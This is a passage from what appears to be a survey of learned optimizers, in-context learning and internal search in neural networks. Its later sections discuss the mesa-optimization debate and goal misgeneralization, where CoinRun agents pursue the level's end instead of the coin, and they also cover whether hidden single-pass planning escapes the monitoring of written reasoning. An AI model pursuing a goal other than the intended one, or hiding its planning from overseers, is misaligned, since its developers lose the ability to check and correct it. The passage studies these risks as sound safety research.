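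Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Celo* that tracing the effect of $\phi$ through thousands of inner steps gives very noisy estimates. Their outer loop instead runs the inner loop with $\phi + \varepsilon$ and $\phi - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random change, then moves $\phi$ toward whichever did better, in proportion to the difference.

A network with one parameter shows how such an optimizer can fail. Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, training starts at $\theta = 1$, and the update rule's only learned parameter is the step size $\phi$. The gradient is $a\theta$, so each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \phi a$. If every training problem has $a = 1$, the outer loop learns a step size of 1, which reaches the minimum in one step. On a problem with $a = 4$, each step then multiplies $\theta$ by $-3$, so training diverges.

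Training on more varied problems helps a learned optimizer generalize, but makes it less effective on each training problem. If the outer loop gives equal weight to $a = 1$ and $a = 4$ and allows a single step, the best step size is about 0.29. This removes half of the loss on the first problem and 97% on the second. Gradient descent with this step size still diverges if $a$ is above 6.8.

Task augmentation is an easy way to get more variety. The outer loop picks a random number $\tau$, divides the network's initial parameters by it, and multiplies the parameters by $\tau$ whenever the network computes an output. The network's initial outputs stay the same, but it learns differently. In the example, $a$ becomes $\tau^2 a$. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) uses values of $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1,000. With that range, one problem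 can stand in for problems whose values of $a$ differ by a factor of up to a trillion.

### VeLO and its failures

The largest attempt at a general-purpose learned optimizer is still VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), which a Google team trained with about 4,000 TPU-months of computing, or thousands of Google's AI chips running for about four weeks. Its training tasks included optimizing image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and even other learned optimizers. VeLO applies a tiny network to each parameter of the model it is training, and a larger network sets the weights of the tiny ones. Users don't need to tune a step size, but they must specify the number of training steps in advance.

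Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each taking under an hour on one chip. They mainly compared it with Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer, after searching for Adam's best step size. VeLO trained faster on all 83 tasks, more than four times faster on about half, and more than 16 times faster on 14%. It also beat a more flexible relative of Adam on over 85% of the tasks, even though the team had tried 1,000 settings of that optimizer per task. But the tasks resembled the ones VeLO had trained on.

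Some results further afield were also good. VeLO matched or beat well-tuned optimizers at detecting objects in photographs and at reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, although its training had included neither. It failed in other places:

- With models above about 500 million parameters it fell behind. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer. Few of its training problems had been even a twentieth as large as 500 million parameters.
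- Its training runs had lasted at most 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO was far better than the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps. Given 200,000 steps or more, it reached a worse result than it had with fewer.
- In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, it did worse than Adam at teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk. With one of the two training methods, the robot only learned to stand still.

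VeLO did better on unfamiliar kinds of network than on familiar kinds that were much larger or trained for longer, so novelty alone doesn't predict the failures. The one-parameter example suggests that this is because a trained rule easily handles new problems whose gradients behave like those it was trained on, however different their subject, but can diverge when the scale changes.

VeLO did less well in an independent test, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023), which compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings on four larger tasks. VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one. On ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, its training loss was more than twice Adam's, though it did best on the held-out photographs. Its results also depended heavily on the number of steps the user specified. When the full budget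 was entered, VeLO reached the target training loss on a task with molecules but missed it on one with advertisements. Entering three-quarters of the budget reversed both results. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the original benchmark overstated VeLO's performance because its tasks were close to the problems VeLO was trained on.

### Cheaper successors

Recent learned optimizers need a tiny fraction of the compute that VeLO needed for training. *Celo* trained for 24 GPU-hours on a small, fixed set of tasks and outperformed VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of new tasks. It learned its update rule first and then a step-size schedule, but the schedule didn't generalize to large models.

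The next version therefore leaves the step size to the user. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) trained an update rule for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with images of 8 by 8 pixels. The rule was then used to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks it was trained on, and beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, the most common variant of Adam. On ImageNet, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps, in a run 25 times longer than any in its training. It also matched AdamW at learning Atari games.

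Much of this generalization comes from what people built into the optimizer, not from its very limited training. Celo2 rescales every update to a standard size. In the one-parameter example, a rule like that moves $\theta$ the same distance whether $a$ is 1 or 4 million, so it can't diverge and ends up hovering within one step of the minimum. The rescaling guarantees this behavior everywhere, which no amount of training on small problems could do for large ones. When Moudgil and colleagues removed the rescaling from a simpler version of Celo2, its loss on a small language model rose from 3.81 to 3.96. Without task augmentation, the loss was 4.42.

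A comparison with Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, suggests how much the learned part of Celo2 contributes. Muon takes a running average of gradients and evens out its size in different directions. One version of Celo2 differed only in that it evened out the output of its learned network instead. On a language model with 124 million parameters, Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the learned rule ended with almost no advantage over the running average. The final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon.

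Most training of learned optimizers restarts each inner run from scratch, so the optimizer is trained much more on the beginning of a run than on the end. To improve performance on long runs, Huang and colleagues developed ELO, which saves the state of a run at its lowest loss and often resumes from there. ELO also trains the optimizer to imitate AdamW or Muon at first, then gradually reduces the imitation. For one simple learned optimizer, ELO raised accuracy on ImageNet from 32% to 75% with the same type of network, compared with 74% for AdamW. Applied to Celo2, it beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones.

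Of these systems, the optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) took the least compute to train, less than one GPU-hour. It sets the weights on averages of past gradients from different periods. Choi, Maulana and Jung tested it on 12 tasks that it had not trained on and measured each optimizer's average gain over Adam with default settings. Their optimizer gained 5.3%, VeLO gained 4.5%, and Celo2 lost 6.0%, apparently because Celo2 ran with its recommended settings rather than a step size tuned for each task. For the language models, they used Adam instead of their optimizer on the first and last layers.

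The ranking also changed from task to task. On an image transformer, VeLO was the best of the learned optimizers, with 35% accuracy against 31% for the new optimizer and 16% for Celo2. On several networks for classifying documents by their citations, VeLO did worse than both the new optimizer and another called μLO. Choi and colleagues also report that their optimizer matched Adam on a language model with 110 million parameters. This is weak evidence, because probably neither optimizer trained the model properly. Both losses were 7.41, about twice what the same optimizers achieved on a model 25 times smaller.

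| Optimizer | Computing used to train it | Largest language model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 4,000 TPU-months | 8 billion parameters | Unstable, worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | Better than tuned AdamW |
| Celo2 trained with ELO | Under 7 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | Better than AdamW, worse than Muon |
| Choi and colleagues' optimizer | 0.87 GPU-hours | 110 million | Same loss as Adam |

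Trained optimizers fail on some problems outside their training set, as the theorems predict. But the same theorems apply to hand-designed optimizers, which still work across a huge range of model sizes. Later trained optimizers narrowed the gap mainly by borrowing the features that make hand-designed ones robust, and only a little by training on more varied problems.

### Reinforcement-learning rules

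Learned rules have done better in reinforcement learning, where VeLO struggled. *Disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a trained network that replaces the whole learning rule. People normally specify what an agent should predict, such as an action's total future reward, and how it should learn from its mistakes. Here the agent makes some predictions with no assigned meaning, and the trained network computes the loss for those predictions and for the agent's choices. The outer loop runs a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and adjusts the shared network to improve their performance.

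*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57, a rule produced from 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on Atari, averaged over the middle half of the results, and beat the earlier hand-designed rules. On the usual scale for these games, a random player scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The rule was trained on the same games it was tested on, so this score is little evidence of how well it generalizes.

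Better evidence comes from environments that played no part in finding the rule. Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the training environments to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested the two rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that the rules beat or rivaled the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that using more training environments, with greater variety, made the rules stronger. The rules also worked for agents with far more parameters and data than those in the outer loop, a kind of scaling that VeLO had trouble with. All the test environments are still games or game-like tasks, so they cover a fairly narrow range of the problems reinforcement learning might face.

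### How attention can take a gradient step

When a model learns from examples in its prompt, processing those examples is the inner loop. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how a transformer's attention layers could carry out this loop by gradient descent.

Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output at 3. An ordinary program could fit a line $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$ and reducing half the sum of squared errors. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent gives

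$$w = 0.1\,(1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4) = 1,$$

so the prediction at 3 is 3. The right answer is 6.

An attention layer computes a weighted sum. Each item in the prompt supplies a key and a value, the current position supplies a query, and in the simplest version, linear attention, each value's weight is its key times the query. The layer can take the gradient step as follows:

1. Use each example's input as its key, which gives keys of 1 and 2.
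2. Use each example's output times the step size as its value, which gives 0.2 and 0.4.
3. Use the new input, 3, as the query. The weights are then 3 and 6.
4. Add up the weighted values: $3 \times 0.2 + 6 \times 0.4 = 3$.

The layer makes the same prediction without storing $w$. For a second step, the layer also predicts the examples' outputs and subtracts these predictions from the actual outputs, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. The next layer repeats the procedure on these errors and adds 1.5, for a total of 4.5. A third layer reaches 5.25.

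The construction proves only that attention can work this way. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems and found that it made nearly the same predictions as one well-chosen gradient step. So training can find the construction, at least when the layer is trained only on regression.

The correspondence is more general than this example. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, review a known identity for any linear layer trained by gradient descent. If the layer starts with weights $W_0$ and sees inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ during training, its output for a new input $q$ is

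$$W_T q = W_0 q + \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\,(x_t \cdot q),$$

where $v_t$ is minus the step size times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at step $t$. The sum is linear attention over the whole training history. But most language models use softmax attention, where the weights must add up to 1. Schlegel and colleagues point out that adding a key then changes the output abruptly, however small its value. The identity therefore doesn't carry over exactly to ordinary transformers, and it is unclear how closely they follow it.

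A layer with a fixed step size also has the weakness of a trained update rule. If the examples are (3, 6) and (6, 12), the true slope is still 2, but the first step overshoots to 9, the second goes to $-22.5$, and more layers increase the error further.

MesaNet, which von Oswald and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, avoids this by design. Each of its layers solves a whole least-squares problem at every position in the text, with a small penalty for large weights. Without the penalty, the slope is $\sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$, which is 2 for both sets of examples. This requires more computation whenever the model runs. MesaNet contains an optimizer with an explicit objective, but its designers chose that objective, and it concerns only how well a layer fits its inputs. This is very different from the planning researchers have looked for in game-playing networks.

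### From memorizing tasks to learning new ones

Whether a model learns to learn from its prompt depends on how many different tasks it trains on. In 2022, Louis Kirsch and colleagues made many tasks by applying random linear transformations to the pixels of handwritten digits and shuffling the labels. Transformers trained on few tasks memorized them. Large enough transformers trained on enough tasks could use examples in the prompt to learn to classify images from datasets they had never seen.

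Allan Raventós and colleagues measured such a threshold in 2023 for linear regression with eight inputs. Each task was a set of eight weights, which the transformer had to infer from noisy examples. With few training tasks, the transformer behaved as if the true weights had to be one of the sets it had trained on, and it did badly on new ones. It began to behave like ridge regression somewhere between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ training tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty for large weights, and it works for any set of weights of ordinary size.

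The training tasks were still sparse at that point. A grid of 16,384 points in eight dimensions has only about 3.4 values per dimension, so a model that picked the closest remembered task would often be far off. The training data also gave no advantage to ridge regression, since a Bayesian who knew the 16,384 tasks would still do slightly better on them. The transformer switched to ridge regression anyway, presumably because memorizing the tasks means storing about 131,000 numbers, while ridge regression is one short procedure. This is the same choice as the one between the list and the loop, and here the network's built-in bias favored the procedure.

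The threshold is specific to this setup and could change with the number of inputs or the size of the model. The new tasks also closely resembled the earlier ones, because they were all linear and their weights came from the same distribution. A model that has learned ridge regression is strongly biased toward linear functions and will do badly on a target like the cubic $f_2$.

### Networks trained on random programs

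The set of all programs is the most varied source of tasks imaginable. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to predict the outputs of randomly sampled programs, so that the networks would approximate the universal prior. What the networks learned transferred to other algorithmic sequences.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) let a second network choose the programs. Both networks start with random parameters. The generator writes short programs in a minimal language, a computer runs them, and the learner predicts their output one byte at a time. The generator's reward is high when a program's output pushes the learner's parameters in the direction they have moved since the halfway point of training so far. The reward is low for random bytes, which push the parameters in no consistent direction, and for sequences the learner has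 mastered, which hardly push them at all. The team first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by printing random bytes.

The learner never trained on natural data, yet it became steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music as training continued. Its loss followed a curve of the form

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing and $E$ is the level at which the loss would flatten out. Training on programs from a fixed prior that favors short ones improved the loss much more slowly, even though that prior includes every program the generator could write. Most short programs are dull. By round 512, the generator had found programs for Fibonacci numbers and for quadratic sequences, while 164 million programs from the fixed prior included neither.

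The difference was even larger for learning from the prompt. After enough examples, the self-play model almost always reversed strings, simulated a stack and recalled paired items correctly, and it improved at finding the sum, maximum and minimum of numbers. Models trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of learning any of the six tasks. A wide variety of training tasks is therefore not enough, at least at this scale, if too few of them involve skills the model can reuse.

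Cowsik and colleagues also trained models on sequences from random grammars, data that people designed to resemble language. These models did better than those trained by self-play on text and code, but much worse on images, music and speech. The more specialized bias thus led to the kind of trade-off one would expect from the theorems, but this trade-off was among problems that people actually have.

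"Zero data" is a slight exaggeration. The team used losses on real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, and picked the reward after trying several in small experiments. The largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it isn't known whether the trend continues at the size of current language models.

Self-play is consistent with the limit that Ebtekar and colleagues proved, which rules out creating knowledge about the world from nothing. The limit doesn't cover computing time, and self-play saves a learner time by finding patterns in advance, such as copying and counting, that occur in many kinds of data. Facts about a particular world still have to come from data, as Cowsik and colleagues accept.

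## Whether training produces search inside a model

A model can learn from examples in its prompt without planning. Researchers first debated from general principles whether training would produce a model that plans internally, and have since looked inside several networks to find out.

### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training favors internal search because search is a compact way to represent complicated behavior. Suppose a network has to solve one long maze. It could store every turn, which takes 10,000 bits if there are 10,000 junctions with two exits each, or it could contain a general maze-solving procedure, which might take 2,000 bits however long the maze is. A base optimizer with a strong enough preference for short descriptions would select the procedure, even if training included only that maze.

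Their other argument concerns variety. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, and the environment contains $N$ situations that each need a completely different policy. Producing a model that can do $x$ bits of its own searching in each situation uses up $f(x)$ bits, and training spreads the rest over all the situations. Each situation therefore receives

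$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits. Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x) = 100x^2$. With ten situations, the best value of $x$ is 0.05, so the model should do almost no searching. With 1,000 situations the best value is 5, which gives each situation 12.5 bits instead of the 10 it would get without search. From 2,000 situations upward, all of the training should go into building the search procedure.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most questionable is that one search procedure works equally well in all situations, yet the situations share nothing a fixed policy could exploit. Real situations have a lot in common, and a network can exploit that with heuristics that involve no search.

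They also expected some features of training to make search less likely. A penalty on running time would favor working out good responses during training instead of when the model runs. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it might never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place. Memory should make search more likely, because a model that can store intermediate results has more time to compute.

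### Why efficient search can be general

Trying complete plans one by one is impractical when plans have many steps. Wentworth argued in 2022 that good search avoids this by using heuristics, and that there are general ways to produce them. One way is to relax the problem by ignoring most of its constraints, then use the solution to this easier version as a guide to the original.

In a maze, one can relax the problem by ignoring the walls. The shortest route is then a straight line, whose length is easy to calculate. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses this length to estimate the distance left. At each step, it explores the square with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated distance left. Suppose the goal is ten squares east of the start on an open grid. A search that spreads evenly in all directions explores 181 squares before reaching the goal, while A* explores ten.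 Adding walls can make A* explore more squares, but it still finds the shortest route because the straight-line estimate is never too high.

The same heuristic works for any goal in the maze, since one only has to measure distances to the new goal. But it depends on the environment, because it helps only where squares close together on the map tend to have short routes between them. Wentworth expects heuristics that depend on the environment but not on the goal to be common, because an environment's main constraints tend to be the same for many goals.

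This is why the argument doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose someone randomly shuffles the squares' positions on the map but keeps the connections between them, so that a door can lead anywhere. The heuristic of exploring the known square nearest the goal on the map then does no better, on average, than giving every square a random number and exploring the known square with the lowest. Ordinary mazes are a small part of this shuffled class, and the heuristic's gains on them are offset by losses on mazes where map distance is misleading.

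Wentworth also argues that search procedures call themselves to solve subproblems. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle might first look for one to Sacramento. If the program takes its goal as an input, it can reuse the same code for every intermediate stop, whereas a program with Seattle built in would need separate code for Sacramento. So a search procedure that accepts many goals, a property Wentworth calls retargetability, would be useful even in a model with one fixed final goal. Engineers could redirect such a model if they could find where it represents the goal.

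### The compute-budget objection

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) objected that the compression argument relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. Human programmers like short programs because their time is worth more than the computer's. But a very short program can be extremely slow. For example, a program can sort a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items.

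Gradient descent works under different limits because the architecture fixes the amount of computation and memory in advance. Training looks for the parameters that give the best approximate answers within those limits. Vendrov's example allows at most 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Computation used for search is unavailable for anything else, such as a better set of heuristics. Vendrov thought training might well produce a "diffuse bundle of heuristics".

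This is a strong objection to the single-maze example, because the solution with the shortest description isn't always the fastest. It is a weaker objection to the whole position of Hubinger and colleagues, who had already predicted that time penalties would work against search. Vendrov also allowed for an exception in randomly generated mazes, which may have no shortcuts for a model to learn instead of search.

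Transformers have another limit, which NicholasKees and janus (2022) describe in *Searching for Search*. Their layers don't share weights, so if a search procedure needs to evaluate positions at five stages, training has to produce five separate evaluators. A procedure that is short in an ordinary programming language can therefore be long when a transformer implements it.

Wentworth's points about relaxation and recursion were partly a reply to Vendrov. Vendrov conceded that general ways of generating heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained models, despite the extra computation, and added Wentworth's reply to the essay as a caveat. But Vendrov still rejected the compression argument for current networks and thought recursion would favor search only in recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly.

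Vendrov also used the word "search" more narrowly than Wentworth, for processes that evaluate many candidates. The networks that researchers have since examined don't fit either definition well. Several of them build up many possible paths in parallel, which suits a network that can run few steps in sequence but do a lot of computation in each.

### Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player must push boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planner.

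The network stores its working state in 96 channels. Each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of the channels represent future movements. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel at the next two. The network builds such a route as follows:

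1. It activates movement channels next to the boxes and the targets.
2. At each step, learned weights extend these fragments by a square or so, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two routes would move a box in different directions from the same square, the more active one suppresses the other.

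Several interventions support this account. Erasing the path channels' memory of earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for box movements made the network take a different action 86.3% of the time. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but soon only one was. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

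Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an internal optimizer. This seems right under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, if activation strength counts as a score. The scores differ from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. The path channels don't represent this penalty. The network usually chooses short routes anyway, because they connect a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

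The mechanism is general within Sokoban. Moving a target changes the goal, and the network plans a new route. It trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. However, its plans consist only of movements on a grid, and there is no evidence that one could give it a different kind of goal, such as keeping a box away from a certain square. The architecture also makes this algorithm unusually easy to learn by applying the same weights to every square and running its layers several times per move.

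### Chess

Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that a network able to play chess well on its own would have to learn something like tree search. This can be tested on Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that normally combines a network with a programmed tree search. The network can also choose a move without that search, in one pass through its 15 layers. Playing this way, it is rated above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

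Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and a rook then delivers checkmate. The researchers asked whether the network represents the rook's move before it has chosen the knight's.

The researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from a slightly different input and measures the effect on the output. Replacing the activity at the square where White's second move would land had an effect equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding two squares with obvious roles, the most important other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only 37%. The researchers also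 trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activity, and it identified White's second move with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but it concerns only the best line of play, and search would involve comparing alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network does consider several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position. Leela's network is also trained to match the choices of the engine's tree search, which gives it an unusually strong push toward looking ahead. Its look-ahead is therefore weaker evidence about networks that aren't trained on the results of a search.

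The network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the correct move if stopped at middle layers, but its final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles that met similar criteria to Jenner and colleagues' set. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network usually played a quiet move instead of the correct one.

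The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. A probe could still read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Later layers, however, gave more weight to safety and less to attack. Sandmann and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the activity of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

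That figure probably overstates how often caution was suppressing a solution that look-ahead had found. On a more general set of puzzles, the same steering also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved without it. Sacrifices are often correct in puzzles, so a general push toward aggressive play should help even when the network hasn't worked out the solution. A more direct test used forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and where the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting a single connection that carries information about the later move removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them.

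The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues took the tree search used in Leela's training and ran it on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its weight on average. The network presumably learned caution from ordinary games, where it is useful, and also applies it in rare positions where it is harmful. Steering can change this preference for safe moves, but none of these studies isolated a representation of the goal of winning that one could replace with another goal.

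### Graph search

A graph is a set of points with connections between them, and finding a path through one is a simple model of many planning problems. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on graphs with one-way connections and no loops. Given a start and a goal, each model had to name the next point on a path between them, without writing anything else.

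What the models learned depended on the training graphs. Randomly generated graphs seldom require looking more than one or two steps ahead. A model trained on them was right 93% of the time when it had to look four steps ahead, but only 26% of the time at five. Another model, trained equally on every distance up to 20 in graphs designed to make shortcuts useless, scored at least 96% on every test. When the training graphs required looking at most 12 steps ahead, accuracy was still 96% at 14 steps but fell to about 50% from 17 onward.

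Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the algorithm by tracing which connections between positions in the input affected the answer. For each point, the model keeps a record of other points reachable from it, and each layer merges these records. If the record for point 1 includes point 3, and the record for point 3 includes point 5, the model can add point 5 to the record for point 1. The distance covered can double at each layer, from one step to two, then four. The researchers found this algorithm in more than 90% of the examples they checked for the model trained on all distances, and in at most 5% for an untrained model.

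The algorithm accepts any point in the graph as its goal, so it is fully retargetable within this task. It also suits a transformer, which can run only a limited number of sequential steps, because it follows all paths at once. It finds routes as a route finder does, though Vendrov might not call it search, since the model never proposes a path and evaluates it.

The models had more trouble learning the algorithm as graphs grew. With eight layers, almost no training runs succeeded on the largest graphs, which had around 50 points. On graphs of up to 31 points, increasing the model from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters didn't consistently reduce the amount of training it needed. An architecture that can run an algorithm may therefore still fail to learn it.

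Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, studied this difference using graphs with several equally long branches from one center. The model is given the end of one branch and has to name the first point on it. Each model they trained was given branches of a single length, so it had no easier cases to learn from first. A small transformer learned to plan three steps ahead, and the much larger GPT-4o learned to plan five. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026 that the researchers could test but not train, reached seven steps with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off. These limits are generous, because a model only had to do detectably better than chance to count as succeeding.

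Direct training on six, seven or eight steps failed completely, but some models trained on shorter branches could handle up to eight. These models could evidently carry out the longer procedure but couldn't learn it when only a complete solution improved the score. Hubinger and colleagues predicted this difficulty for gradient descent. A mixture of easy and hard problems seems to remove it, which would explain why Saparov and colleagues' models could look so much further ahead. Xu and colleagues' task is also a better test of chaining steps than of search, because each point on a branch has only one predecessor and working backward from the end therefore involves no choices.

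One way around the limits of ordinary transformers is to apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so that the model has to learn each subroutine only once. According to *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026), extra repetitions let such a model solve harder graph problems than it trained on, up to a limit that depends on the training.

### Planning between words in language models

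Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and researchers have looked for signs that they plan further ahead within a single pass. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning forward if an internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word, and as planning backward if the representation also causes it to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

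In their simplest test, the model completes a sentence about someone who handles financial records. The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an". The largest Qwen-3 model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features that represented the later word made models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying those features corrected many of the mid-sized models' mistakes.

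The models planned much less when completing rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen altered the models' representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line. The largest model then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the rest of the line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original wording had. Jack Lindsey and colleagues found more planning in an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a line ending in "grab it", the model already represented "rabbit", and changing that representation altered both the rhyme and the words before it.

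A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. But replacing that activity changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where it worked 63% of the time at the most effective layer. The other models kept using the last word of the first line, so the information at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme.

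Hanna and Ameisen describe these abilities as piecemeal, because a model can have one mechanism for choosing between "a" and "an" and another for rhymes. Researchers can sometimes change the goal by altering a representation, but the goal is only a word or a sound a short distance ahead, which falls far short of general-purpose search. The strongest models may be able to do more in one pass than this evidence suggests, because the open models in these studies are much weaker and planning increased with size.

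### Search written out in text

A model that writes down its reasoning gains the kind of memory that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favor search. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out each step backward along a branch solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

Problems with real choices are harder. Depth-first search follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the last point with an unexplored branch. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to produce the next move in such a search. Three layers were enough for all the graph sizes they tried, but learning became harder as graphs grew. Larger models also needed more computation to learn the task.

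Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that gradient descent can teach a two-layer transformer to write out depth-first search and apply it to new graphs. The proof requires a carefully chosen set of training examples. They also proved that a transformer with $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, can look ahead

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps before choosing each move. With eight layers, that is 33 steps. This second result shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

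Reinforcement learning can also produce written search from simple examples. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes an agent exploring branching trees. After training on one-level trees, the agent's success rate falls exponentially with tree depth. Further training on two-level trees is enough for it to learn depth-first search and handle deeper trees. The analysis simplifies this second stage by freezing most of the model's weights.

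Written search comes closest to Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search, because a user can state a new goal in the prompt and the model can write a plan for it. It is also easier to monitor than search within one pass. Xu and colleagues argue that if models can't plan far ahead internally, they will have to write down the reasoning that complex tasks require, where people can check it. But single passes through the network still determine which options the model writes down and which one it prefers, so something other than the goal in the prompt may also guide the search. In the same way, Leela's preference for safe moves could outweigh a winning line it had already found.

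## Which goals generalize from training

If two goals lead to the same action in every training situation, the inductive bias of the training process determines which one an agent learns. Hubinger and colleagues had only a hypothetical example of this, an agent that goes to red objects instead of doors. Three years later, researchers trained agents that failed in much the same way.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, one of the ProcGen games, a character starts at the left of a randomly generated level and earns a reward for getting past enemies and other obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this version until they played well, then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else.

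The agents handled the obstacles as skillfully as before, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They played as if their goal were to reach the right-hand end, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin on every training level. Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralization**, where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. If the change had merely confused the agents, they would have run into enemies.

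In another of their experiments, the agent's behavior was less clearly a mistake. The researchers trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It preferred the gem. Both "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" were consistent with its training, and the network happened to favor color over shape.

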